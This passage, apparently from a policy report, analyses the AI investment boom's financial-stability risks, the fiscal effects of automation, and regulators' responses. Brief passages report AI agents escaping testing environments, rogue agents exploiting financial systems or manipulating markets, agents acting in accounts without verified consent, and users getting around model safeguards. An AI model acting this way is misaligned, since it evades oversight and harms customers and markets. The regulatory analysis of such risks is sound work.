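The largest AI companies are very profitable, unlike most dotcom companies. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, and its revenue had doubled in a year, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, it could pay the whole Ohio guarantee with less than two quarters' profit. But the guarantee would probably fall due when AI companies were failing, and Nvidia's profits would then be much lower.

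Demand for computing also looks more solid than demand for internet cables did in 2000. When the telecoms boom ended, most of the newly laid fibre carried no traffic. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that it expected to be short of computing capacity until at least the middle of 2026. Full data centres are good evidence that people want what AI companies sell, but not that they will pay enough to cover the companies' costs. A developer that sells its services at a loss that investors cover can keep a data centre just as busy as a profitable one can.

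A bust might also do less damage to the American economy than the size of the boom suggests. Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centres had so far raised American output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. The contribution is small because most of the money goes on imports, such as chips from Taiwan. If companies stopped buying the chips, Taiwan's economy would suffer much of the loss.

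Furman's 0.6% and Gopinath's two points are compatible because Furman estimated what the boom had added, while Gopinath assumed a crash on the scale of 2000. Such a crash could take share prices well below the level they would have reached without AI. Furman's estimate is a good reason to doubt that the American economy would collapse without data centres. But it is weak evidence about financial stability, since a small industry can cause a crisis if the wrong institutions have lent to it.

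### Is it more like 2000 or 2008?

The size of the losses does not explain why 2008 was worse than the dotcom crash. Companies on the Nasdaq, the exchange where most dotcom shares traded, lost about $5 trillion of market value between March 2000 and October 2002. Subprime mortgages (home loans to Americans with poor credit) outstanding in 2007 totaled about $1.3 trillion. Even if all of them had become worthless, the loss would have been about a quarter of the Nasdaq loss.

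But shareholders bore most of the dotcom losses, whereas banks had borrowed heavily to hold mortgages before the 2008 crisis. Lehman Brothers had assets worth about 30 times its equity, so a fall of a little over 3% in their value would wipe out that equity. It also had to renew much of its borrowing every day. Other banks kept mortgage investments in separate vehicles that depended on short-term loans, and had to step in when lenders refused to renew those loans. Citigroup took $49 billion of such assets back onto its balance sheet in December 2007.

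| | Dotcom crash | 2008 crisis | AI boom in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had most to lose | Shareholders, then telecoms companies' lenders | Banks and other holders of mortgage debt | Shareholders, then private lenders and bondholders |
| Lenders' leverage | Mostly moderate | About 30 at some investment banks | Moderate at large banks, unclear at many nonbanks |
| Could funding disappear overnight? | Rarely | Often | Rarely for data-centre bonds, more easily for hedge funds |
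| Security for the loans | Cables and equipment | Houses | Data centres and chips |

ECB staff see several resemblances to 2008, including off-balance-sheet debt, doubtful credit ratings and leverage outside the banks. These are good reasons to distrust the published figures, but the resemblance is weaker on the most important point, the risk of a run. The Hyperion bondholders cannot demand repayment at short notice, so the project cannot suffer the kind of run that hit Citigroup's vehicles. The ECB expects that if earnings disappoint, the debt would appear on hyperscalers' balance sheets "gradually".

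The closest match to the AI boom is the telecoms boom, which ended at the same time as the dotcom boom. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay cables, and the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent money to their own customers. When those customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the sales. Bondholders also lost heavily, but the banks survived. Barr said that the hyperscalers' total investment and debt had not yet passed those of the telecoms companies, although 樊 reports that the hyperscalers' pace of investment may soon exceed theirs.

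The present boom could still become more like 2008, and leverage at the nonbanks is the most important thing to watch. American law allows a business development company to borrow up to twice its own money. At that limit, it would have to lose a third of its assets before its lenders lost anything. If most AI loans belong to funds like this, the banks that lend to them are fairly safe. If the loans belong to funds that borrow ten times their own money, or to insurers that have quietly reinsured the risk with each other, a much smaller loss on the loans would be enough to cause losses at the banks. Supervisors would need loan-by-loan data from the nonbanks to tell which is the case, and Johnson and Klemmer asked for such data when they wrote about private credit.

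They would also need to know how much of the rent tenants pay from customer revenue and how much from investors' money, and how many data centres depend on the same few tenants. If a lender has loans to 20 data centres and OpenAI rents 15 of them, repayment of those 15 loans depends on OpenAI paying its rent, and the lender's own accounts may not show that concentration.

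## What could advanced AI do to public finances?

Advanced AI would probably improve public finances if it made economies grow faster and most people kept working. It could damage them if income moved from wages to profits, which governments tax more lightly, while more people needed support. Governments have little room to absorb such a shock. For example, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion for 2026 and expects federal debt to reach 120% of GDP in 2036.

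### Less tax from wages

In this illustrative example, a worker earns 100 a year, and the government collects 30 of it in tax. The employer then replaces the worker with software that costs 40 and does the same job, so the employer's profit rises by 60. The software's supplier makes a profit of 20 after paying its own costs. Taxing the combined profit of 80 at 21%, the US federal rate for companies, raises 16.8, so the government collects 13.2 less than before.

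| What could make up the missing 13.2 | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| The worker finds another job and pays 30% tax | A wage of 44 |
| Companies produce more and pay 21% tax on the extra profit | Extra profit of about 63 |
| The government raises its tax on profits | A rate of 37.5% |
| The government taxes the software | About 42% of its price |

The software tax has to raise more than 13.2 because it reduces the employer's profit and therefore the tax collected on that profit. In the first row, the worker could take a pay cut of more than half and the government would still break even, because it would collect tax on both the new wage and the higher profits. Automation therefore hurts the budget most when people stay out of work or can find only very low-paid jobs.

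The example leaves out the tax shareholders pay on dividends and the wages the supplier pays its own staff, both of which would narrow the gap. But if the supplier is in another country, the government may also lose the 4.2 in tax on the supplier's profit.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, has estimated the effect of such a shift on a whole country. In a scenario from its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075-76, and profits rise by the same amount. The OBR puts the average tax rate at 46% on wages and 27% on profits, so the shift would cost the government 20% × (46% − 27%), or 3.8% of GDP a year. That is about as much as Britain's departmental budget for education.

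The Office for Budget Responsibility calls this scenario "highly stylised" and places it at the upper end of what researchers have considered. It is not a forecast, and it assumes that AI leaves total output unchanged, which excludes AI's main potential benefit, higher output. A broader measure of labour's share of British income has stayed near 55% since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread through the economy.

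### What else could governments tax?

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, consider what would happen if wages became a very small part of the economy. Let a be the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software, so that workers receive 1 − a. Let e measure how strongly people reduce their work when the government takes more of their pay. If the tax rate is t, output shrinks in proportion to (1 − t) raised to the power e(1 − a). The tax rate that raises the most money is then 1 / [1 + e(1 − a)], and the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

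(1 − a) / [1 + e(1 − a)]

The table sets e at 0.5 for illustration.

| Capital's share of output | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 83% | 33% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

American governments collect about 25% of GDP in tax. On these assumptions, once capital's share passed about 71%, no tax on wages could raise that much by itself. But a smaller share of a larger output can still be more money. If AI tripled output, 18% of the new total would be more than 50% of the old one. This would help a government repay its existing debt, though the cost of pensions and public services would probably rise as the country got richer.

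Korinek and Lockwood favour shifting taxation towards consumption. A consumption tax with a constant rate falls on people who live on wealth as well as those who live on wages, and unlike a tax on investment income, it does not make saving less attractive. The rate would have to be about 37.5% to replace all existing American taxes. The United States has no national value-added tax, so it would first need to build much of the system. A surprise increase would also fall on people's existing savings, including those of pensioners who have already paid tax on their wages.

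The same reasoning counts against the software tax in the example. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when households buy them, but not when companies use them in production, because taxing companies' use would discourage useful investment. They would tax AI capital directly only in a much more speculative future, in which autonomous AI systems accumulate resources that no human consumes. In that case, a simple version of their model gives a yearly tax of around 4% on that capital.

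### More people who need support

Unemployment raises government spending as well as reducing tax revenue. American unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The worker in the example would receive about 25, which would raise the government's first-year loss from 13.2 to 38.2.

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF workshop in December 2025, where about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts discussed two scenarios for the following five years. In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within that time and becomes technically able to do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. The organisers based this timetable on the projections of AI companies' leaders, who expect much faster change than is typical in economic forecasts.

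The scenarios differ in how quickly people adopt the technology. In the slower one, regulation, public resistance and a lack of infrastructure hold back adoption, and in 2027 investors begin to doubt the companies that borrowed to build data centres. In the faster one, AI agents help spread the technology, and some companies operate with few or no employees.

Participants expected governments to collect less tax from wages in both scenarios, even allowing for higher pay among people who kept their jobs. They thought higher corporate taxes would recover only part of the loss, partly because capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Countries that buy most of their AI services from abroad would suffer most. Governments would also have to spend more on support, and participants wanted that support to depend less on having had a job. They advised against blunt "robot taxes" and favoured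 taxing unusually high profits and individuals' income from capital.

These are informed judgements about a deliberately difficult case, and the IMF note does not estimate how much revenue governments would lose. The conclusions also depend heavily on the assumed speed of AI progress. If AI took 20 years to reach the same level, many of the people it displaced would have retired anyway.

In the most extreme cases, participants expected pressure for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

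### Could faster growth pay for it?

Faster growth makes existing debt smaller relative to the economy. If output ends up 16% higher than expected, a debt that would have been 100% of GDP is only 86%. People and companies also earn more and pay more tax, and fewer people need benefits.

The Trump administration assumes growth of 3% a year, partly because of AI, while others assume 2%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). The administration projects that this growth, together with tariffs and lower interest rates, will halve the deficit over ten years. Lawder and Cowan reported that the CBO expects AI to add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. But the CBO based its forecast on economic conditions in early December 2025, so it could not account for anything AI companies have released since.

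Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a more optimistic case from economists at Yale, in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade, and displaced workers gradually move into new jobs. The deficit would then shrink. The economists warned that lighter taxes on capital and higher interest rates could offset some of the gain, according to Fortune (2026).

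Dynan and colleagues looked 30 years ahead by adding different effects of AI to the CBO's projection that federal debt will reach 175% of GDP by 2056.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | None | – | 175% of GDP |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| Inequality rises, with or without job losses | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 126% |
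| Many people lose work permanently | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |
| The same, but wages also rise for the richest fifth | 1 point | Workers and owners of capital in the richest fifth | 81% |

Debt is lower than the CBO projects in every case, even when many people lose their jobs for good. Growing inequality helps the budget because the richest fifth of households pay about 26% of their income in federal tax, compared with about 21% for all households. The last two rows show how much the result depends on whether the income comes from wages or capital. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of only about 15% on the extra capital income, so the same growth reduces debt by 49 points of GDP instead of 94.

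This is good evidence that growth could outweigh the loss of tax on wages. But most of the improvement depends on governments choosing not to spend the gains. In the scenario where everyone gains, debt falls by 39 points. Spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30 of those points, and higher tax revenue relative to GDP for only 2. For example, existing pensioners' benefits rise with prices but not with wages, so pensioners would fall further behind workers. Congress has historically kept many kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP, so Dynan and colleagues say the improvement may be "at least partly illusory".

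In Britain, too, the effect of faster growth on public debt depends on spending. The Office for Budget Responsibility found that an extra 0.3 points of productivity growth a year would reduce debt by about 120% of GDP by 2075-76, but by only a little if spending kept pace with the economy. Even so, growth would leave the government better off, because it could choose between better services and lower debt without making people poorer than they are now.

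In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the US deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. Effects particular to AI could cancel more than half of that gain. These include lost tax revenue, higher interest rates, military competition over AI, and higher pension costs if AI helps people live longer. Harris and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to fix the deficit by itself, and Riedl (2026) agrees in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*.

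### Interest rates on government debt

Suppose a government's debt equals its country's GDP and its taxes cover all spending except interest. If the interest rate and economic growth are both 4%, debt and GDP grow at the same rate and the ratio stays at 100%. If growth rises to 5%, the ratio falls by about one percentage point a year. If the interest rate also rises to 5%, the ratio stays at 100%.

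The Trump administration and Kevin Warsh, before he became chair of the Federal Reserve, used AI's expected productivity gains to argue for lower interest rates. The usual reasoning is that a more productive economy can grow quickly without pushing up prices. The CBO instead expects faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same amount, since companies will want to borrow more to invest. Both could be partly right, because a central bank controls short-term rates and may cut them when inflation is low, while investors largely determine the rate on a 30-year bond. In the scenario where everyone gains, Dynan and colleagues find that debt would be a further 12 percentage points of GDP lower if interest rates did not rise.

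Governments could also have to pay more interest before AI brings in more tax. Barhoumi and colleagues point out that interest rates may rise as soon as investors expect AI to transform the economy, before it has raised productivity. The cost would build up gradually, because a government pays the new rate only on new borrowing and on old debt that it has to replace. Barhoumi and colleagues add that current interest rates give little sign that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon.

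### How governments and banks can drag each other down

When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new bonds pay more. A ten-year bond that pays 4% a year loses nearly 8% of its price if the rate on new bonds rises to 5%. Suppose a bank has assets worth 100, including 20 in these bonds, and funded 8 of the 100 with its own money. It would lose about 1.5, or almost a fifth of its own money. A hedge fund that bought the same bonds with leverage of 10 would lose more than three quarters of its own money.

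A bank gets its money back if it can hold its bonds until they mature. Silicon Valley Bank could not, because its depositors were leaving. So even good news about AI could hurt some banks and funds if it raised expected growth and therefore interest rates. The stronger economy would help banks by reducing defaults on their other loans. They would not get that help if rates rose because investors doubted that the government could repay its debts.

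The government's and banks' financial problems can then make each other worse. If AI puts many people out of work, banks lose money on their loans, while the government collects less tax and has to borrow more. If investors demand a higher interest rate, banks and funds also lose money on the government bonds they already hold. They lend less or sell assets, the economy weakens, and tax revenue falls again. If a large bank fails, the government may have to borrow still more to rescue it.

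In Europe, financial trouble has spread both from banks to governments and from governments to banks. After 2008, the Irish government put about €64 billion into the country's troubled banks, and public debt rose from about 24% of GDP in 2007 to about 120% in 2012, partly because the recession reduced tax revenue. In Greece, the trouble began with the government. In 2012, private investors had to accept losses of more than half the face value of their Greek government bonds, and Greek banks, which held many of them, needed rescuing.

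Investment funds can play the same role as banks. In September 2022, a British plan for tax cuts without matching savings pushed up interest rates. Pension funds that had borrowed to increase their exposure to government bonds had to sell bonds quickly, which raised rates further until the Bank of England began buying bonds. Britain and the United States can stop this cycle more easily than Ireland or Greece could, because their central banks can create the currency their governments borrow in. But a central bank that keeps buying bonds to help a government pay its bills may cause inflation.

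A bust in AI investment could damage public finances even without a bank rescue. The US government went from a surplus in 2000 to a deficit in 2002 after the dotcom crash and a recession reduced tax revenue and Congress cut taxes, even though no large bank needed saving. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that a major economic shock every nine years, roughly the recent pattern, would add about 50% of GDP to British debt by 2075-76. That figure covers shocks of every kind, so it is not an estimate of what an AI crisis would cost.

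### What former officials have said about public finance

The most detailed fiscal work by former officials comes from Karen Dynan and Ben Harris, both former chief economists at the US Treasury, and Douglas Elmendorf, who directed the CBO from 2009 to 2015. According to The Center Square, Elmendorf has seen no sign that Congress is grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending, although its members debate AI safety and national security. Mendonca and Baily's concern about lost jobs is closer to public finance than Paulson's proposals or Gensler's forecast, which are mainly about other subjects.

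The economists' statement of July 2026, which several former officials signed, is much less specific. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that it has only four sentences. None of them mentions taxes. BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026) lists former IMF chief economist Simon Johnson and OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar among the signatories. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, argued that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt but AI may give them only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

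Korinek also helped to organise the IMF workshop and co-wrote the paper on taxation, so the three warnings are not independent. He joined Anthropic's economic research team in March 2026, after finishing the paper. But the British forecaster and Dynan's team reached the same concern about wages using their own figures.

Given the uncertainty, Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments could start some programmes on a small scale now, such as help for displaced workers, and expand them if the worse scenarios come true. Congress could also pass laws that take effect automatically, for example if unemployment stays above a set level. An ordinary recession unrelated to AI might trigger these laws, but people who had lost their jobs would need the help then too.

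## How have regulators and central banks answered?

Serving officials share most of the former officials' worries and usually voiced them first. No serving official appears to have replied publicly to Paulson, whose article came out on 1 December 2026. If anything, he was responding to them, since he wants to build on a task force that President Trump announced in October. So far, officials have mostly produced speeches, letters and plans for further study. Binding rules mainly cover banks and their largest technology suppliers, although some jurisdictions, including the European Union, California and South Korea, also regulate how developers manage the risks of the most capable models.

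### Who spoke first?

Jefferson (2025) addressed the subject in *AI, the economy, and financial stability* as vice chair of the Federal Reserve, a year before Paulson did. Other officials followed during the spring and summer of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Jefferson speaks on AI and financial stability |
| May 2026 | British authorities advise financial firms on cyber risks from frontier AI |
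| 10 June 2026 | The FSB consults on sound practices for adopting AI |
| 17 June 2026 | G7 leaders ask finance ministers and central banks to discuss AI's risks |
| 30 June 2026 | Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England speaks on AI agents |
| Early July 2026 | The Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board publish reports |
| 31 August 2026 | The FSB publishes Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20 |
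| 4 October 2026 | Trump names the leaders of a task force on AI |
| 16 November 2026 | Michael Barr and Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve speak; Gensler calls AI a bubble |
| 1 December 2026 | Paulson's article appears in Arabic |

None of the official statements in the table created a binding rule. But regulators had already noticed most of the dangers Paulson lists when he complained that the government is falling behind, so his disagreement with them is about how fast and how forcefully to act.

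### Breeden's proposals for AI agents

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's serving deputy governor for financial stability, has gone further than most officials in asking what regulators should do about AI agents. In *Agents of change* (2026), she told a European Central Bank forum that AI was improving faster than before. The length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. She admitted that central banks "were surprised this Spring" and should expect more surprises.

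Her most pressing concern was cyberattacks. She said that models anyone can download may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that users can get around their safeguards. If she is right, keeping a dangerous model private gives defenders only a few months to repair their systems.

Breeden therefore wants authorities to plan for several firms failing at once, and to ask how customers would be served until those firms recover. Deposit insurance lets customers get their money back when a bank runs out of it, but there is no equivalent for customers of a solvent bank whose computers have stopped working. She suggested that another bank might take over the stricken bank's basic functions, as in the "Power Banking" programme that Ukraine's central bank launched in 2022 to keep banking services running through wartime blackouts. Alternatively, regulators could require the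 most important firms to keep a completely separate backup system.

Either option would be expensive. A bank that takes over another's payments needs up-to-date records of who owns what, and storing a second copy of those records gives attackers another target. But either would help whether an outage was caused by an attacker, a bad patch or a burst pipe, so its value doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

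Breeden said that firms were mostly using autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk work such as research. She worried that agents might respond to the same trigger in similar ways and make a market fall further. The Bank is running simulations with the BIS and Germany's central bank to find out which design features make agents herd. Breeden also raised the possibility of writing public goals into the agents' objectives, and of a "kill switch" to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

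Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU and Britain must already be able to cancel all their own orders at once, and trading venues there must be able to tell which orders came from an algorithm. But these labels do not show which algorithms are AI agents, so a switch aimed only at agents would need more specific labels.

Switching off the agents could also make a crash worse. Suppose investors, including agents, want to sell 100 shares and buy 80, leaving 20 unsold. If the agents are selling 60 and buying 40, removing them leaves 40 shares for sale and demand for 40, so the market balances. If the agents are selling 60 but buying 70, removing them leaves 40 shares for sale and demand for only 10, so 30 go unsold. An official with minutes to decide would need to know how much of the buying and selling came from agents.

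Breeden posed most of these ideas as questions, and none is a rule. She was more definite about the limits of current regulation, which mostly applies the same requirements whatever technology a firm uses. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, and she thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. Her point about human approval was probably the most important admission in the speech, because many firms and regulators have treated such approval as the main safeguard.

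### The July reports and Bailey's letter

A week after Breeden spoke, PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board had both published reports on the risks that AI models pose to financial institutions. According to Breeden, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also concluded in April that the AI industry's growing use of debt could make a fall in AI-related asset prices more damaging to financial stability. Gensler made a similar argument about debt seven months later, but unlike the committee, he also predicted a recession.

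Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, then wrote to G20 finance ministers about frontier AI. His two previous letters had focused on the conflict in the Middle East and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. In its summary of the new letter, the Financial Stability Board (2026) calls the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". Bailey thought AI could change the speed, scale and cost of attacks enough to undermine confidence across the financial system.

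Bailey asked financial institutions and their suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. Martin reports that the FSB found many countries still had no safeguards on how companies develop, release and deploy advanced models, and that Bailey wanted governments to make closing those gaps a global priority. Bailey's call came three months before Paulson proposed certification. But he did not specify what kind of safeguard he meant, so a government could satisfy him with measures much weaker than a veto over new models.

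The other half of the letter was about leverage in share markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Bailey pointed to hedge funds, strategies that buy whatever has been rising, and leveraged exchange-traded funds, which anyone can buy and which promise a multiple of an index's daily return.

Leveraged exchange-traded funds have to sell when prices fall, even if no investors withdraw money. Suppose a fund is designed to deliver twice the daily return of a group of AI shares. It has $100 from investors and holds $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund loses $10, leaving $90 of investors' money and $190 of shares. To deliver double the return the next day, it can hold only $180 of shares, so it sells $10. An unleveraged fund would not have to sell any. When prices rise, the leveraged fund has to buy more, so these funds amplify price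 moves in both directions.

Bailey worried that a large shock could trigger several such weaknesses at once, including AI and cloud companies' investments in each other. His letter combines Paulson's concern about cyberattacks with Gensler's about overinvestment, though it gives no date for a crash.

The FSB's own plans were modest. It said it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", and was also studying how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence. Even its consultation on sound practices can lead only to advice, because the FSB cannot compel its members to act.

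### What the G20 agreed at Asheville

The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. According to CADE Project's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026), they supported investment in AI while calling for responsible innovation, financial stability and stronger measures against financial crime that uses technology. The outcome carried even less weight than usual because China objected to parts of the text, so the American hosts issued a *G20 Chair's Statement* instead of a joint statement.

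The dispute seems to have been about trade, not AI. Jiji Press' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies* (2026) connects it with criticism of Chinese overcapacity. It is still a bad sign for coordinated rules on AI, since a disagreement over exports was enough to block even a nonbinding text.

The G7, which does not include China, had been slightly more specific in June. Its leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks and opportunities with supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models. Sharing information is useful when thousands of banks have the same software flaw, but it does not require anyone to fix it.

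### Barr and Warsh at the Federal Reserve

Michael Barr, a serving Federal Reserve governor, has spoken about the subject more persistently than anyone else at the Fed. Barr (2026) said that *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* was his fourth speech in a year to deal only with AI. He discussed the borrowing that funds the AI boom, as well as trading, cyberattacks and bank runs.

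Barr shared the FSB's worry that traders using similar models might all make the same mistake, and said manipulated data could have the same effect. He added that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that he also worried about self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets and rogue AI agents that exploit weaknesses in the financial system.

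His evidence on deposits was more concrete. Large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts and could not verify that the customers had authorised them. This shows that some customers, or some criminals, are already using agents for banking, but not that agents have moved enough money to threaten a bank.

Barr wants three safeguards, according to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026): explicit and verified consent for specific actions, technical limits on what an agent can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. If a customer asked an agent to manage her bills, the bank could ask her to confirm the first payment to each new company and stop the agent from moving more than $5,000 a day. A rule might forbid the agent from closing the account, and where no rule applied, it would follow a value such as acting in her interest.

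Verified consent would protect customers from fraud, but it would do little to stop a run. If thousands of companies have told their agents to move cash at the first sign of trouble, every withdrawal is authorised. The technical limit is more promising. If an agent could move only part of the money before its owner had to approve the rest, the bank would gain time to arrange an emergency loan. The owner could still withdraw everything herself, which avoids the main problem with a general freeze. But a bank that imposed such a limit alone might lose customers to its rivals, so a regulator has good reason to impose it on all banks.

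Barr cannot do that by himself, because he stopped being the Federal Reserve's head of supervision in early 2025 and Michelle Bowman now has the job. A year before the Milan speech, he said he worried that the United States would "lower our guardrails" too far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025).

Kevin Warsh, the current chair of the Federal Reserve, spoke in San Francisco on the same day as Barr. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that his staff have begun to model several possible futures. In one, productivity rises, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and unemployment stays low. In others, automation puts many people out of work, or AI disappoints investors and the economy slows. Warsh was also thinking "especially of critical infrastructures",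 because AI empowers bad actors as well as everyone else.

He called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", and said that the most accurate one was probably not among them. Scenarios are a sensible way to plan when nobody can put a probability on each outcome, and these cover both the bust that Gensler expects and the job losses that worry Mendonca and Baily. But a scenario improves stability only if it leads to a decision, such as a higher capital requirement, and Warsh announced no such decision.

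### Bessent's case for adoption

Scott Bessent, the current Treasury secretary, agrees that frontier AI can be dangerous. He summoned bank chiefs to discuss Mythos in April, and after the Asheville meeting he called for more guardrails to stop "non-state actors" from building their own models. But he has criticised alarmism about AI, and he thinks financial regulators have been too restrictive. According to ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Introduces Private-Public Initiative to Advance Secure AI Adoption Across Financial Institutions*, he said his department was moving away from restricting technology and towards recognising that failing to adopt productive tools creates its own risks.

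He has a strong case on cyber defence. A bank that refuses to use frontier models will find its own flaws more slowly than an attacker who uses those models. The argument is weaker for agents that trade or move deposits. A bank that waits a year before allowing such agents may lose some profit, but its caution seems unlikely to endanger anyone else.

The Treasury and the office that supports FSOC have pursued this approach through a series of meetings with companies and regulators. Bowman spoke at a meeting on cybersecurity on 1 May (*Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, 2026). At the fourth meeting, on 19 May, banks, asset managers, insurers, technology firms and regulators met to discuss financial stability and economic security, according to the US Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). A Treasury statement about the series quotes Bessent as wanting regulation to "keep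 pace with technological developments" and enable responsible adoption.

Bessent has both supported and criticized the AI industry. Hussein and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent says 19 finance ministers agreed 'cheap exports' are unsustainable*, report that he accused AI companies of doing a "horrendous job" of explaining themselves to Americans. He has also refused to shield them from liability. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful even if regulators don't understand their models, but it works poorly for a financial crisis. If a developer worth $300 billion caused losses of $1 trillion, it could not pay for most of them, so its shareholders would have too little reason to prevent them. The victims might also struggle to prove which model had caused which loss.

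The American banking agencies excluded agentic AI, where Breeden and Barr see the most need for new thinking, from their guidance on how banks should manage models. State attorneys general have objected. Banks that use agents must still operate safely and obey consumer law, but each bank has to work out for itself how much testing is enough, and examiners have no common standard to hold it to. The best defence of the exclusion is that the older methods assume a model which produces a forecast or a score, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that may differ each time, but this justifies writing separate guidance rather than leaving banks without any.

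### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that Paulson wants to expand is called the Super Intelligence Force. In his executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the force, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reported. The other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology programmes and the government's personnel office.

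Clayton, who leads the force, chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, so he knows financial markets well. But none of the four now runs a financial agency, whereas Paulson wants the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the financial regulators to have a central role. Carter (2026) writes in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance will also take part, so the Treasury would be represented.

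A larger problem is that the force has no statutory authority or budget, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its job is to coordinate the government's work and its contacts with companies, operators of critical infrastructure and the public. It could persuade a regulator to use an existing power, but it cannot create a new one.

Five days earlier, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It calls for stronger internal controls and reviews of AI models, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Stan reports that the accord is one page long and sets no penalties or timetable. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, whose computers many banks use to run their AI models, attended but declined to sign.

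Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and helps to lead the force, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The investigation may well be justified, but a company will hesitate to volunteer reports of near misses to a body whose leaders include the person investigating it. This is a practical argument for Paulson's proposal to make such reports compulsory.

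### Where do Paulson's remedies stand?

No government has adopted Paulson's whole programme, but parts of it existed before he wrote.

| Remedy | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report security breaches | In force for banks | In force for banks and essential services | In force for financial firms and essential services |
| Report dangerous behaviour by models | State law only | No general duty | In force for serious incidents |
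| Certify models before release | Voluntary accord, and safety duties in California | Voluntary testing | Safety duties, but no prior approval |
| Share security tools with weaker institutions | Partly in place | Partly in place | Partly in place |
| Examine AI financing | Under way | Under way | Under way |
| Tighten limits on risky financing | Moving the other way for bank loans | Under study | In force for loan funds, not specific to AI |
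| Expand the task force | Force exists, without legal powers | – | – |
| Make chips affordable for American companies | A stated aim of leadership, no specific remedy | – | – |

**Incident reports.** American banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted their services or is reasonably likely to. The rule covers accidents as well as attacks. In 2022 Congress passed a law to make operators of other critical infrastructure report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the agency responsible repeatedly postponed the detailed rules. In Britain, financial firms have a general duty to tell regulators about serious problems, and operators of services such as power and water must report significant incidents. The EU's DORA requires financial firms to report a major incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

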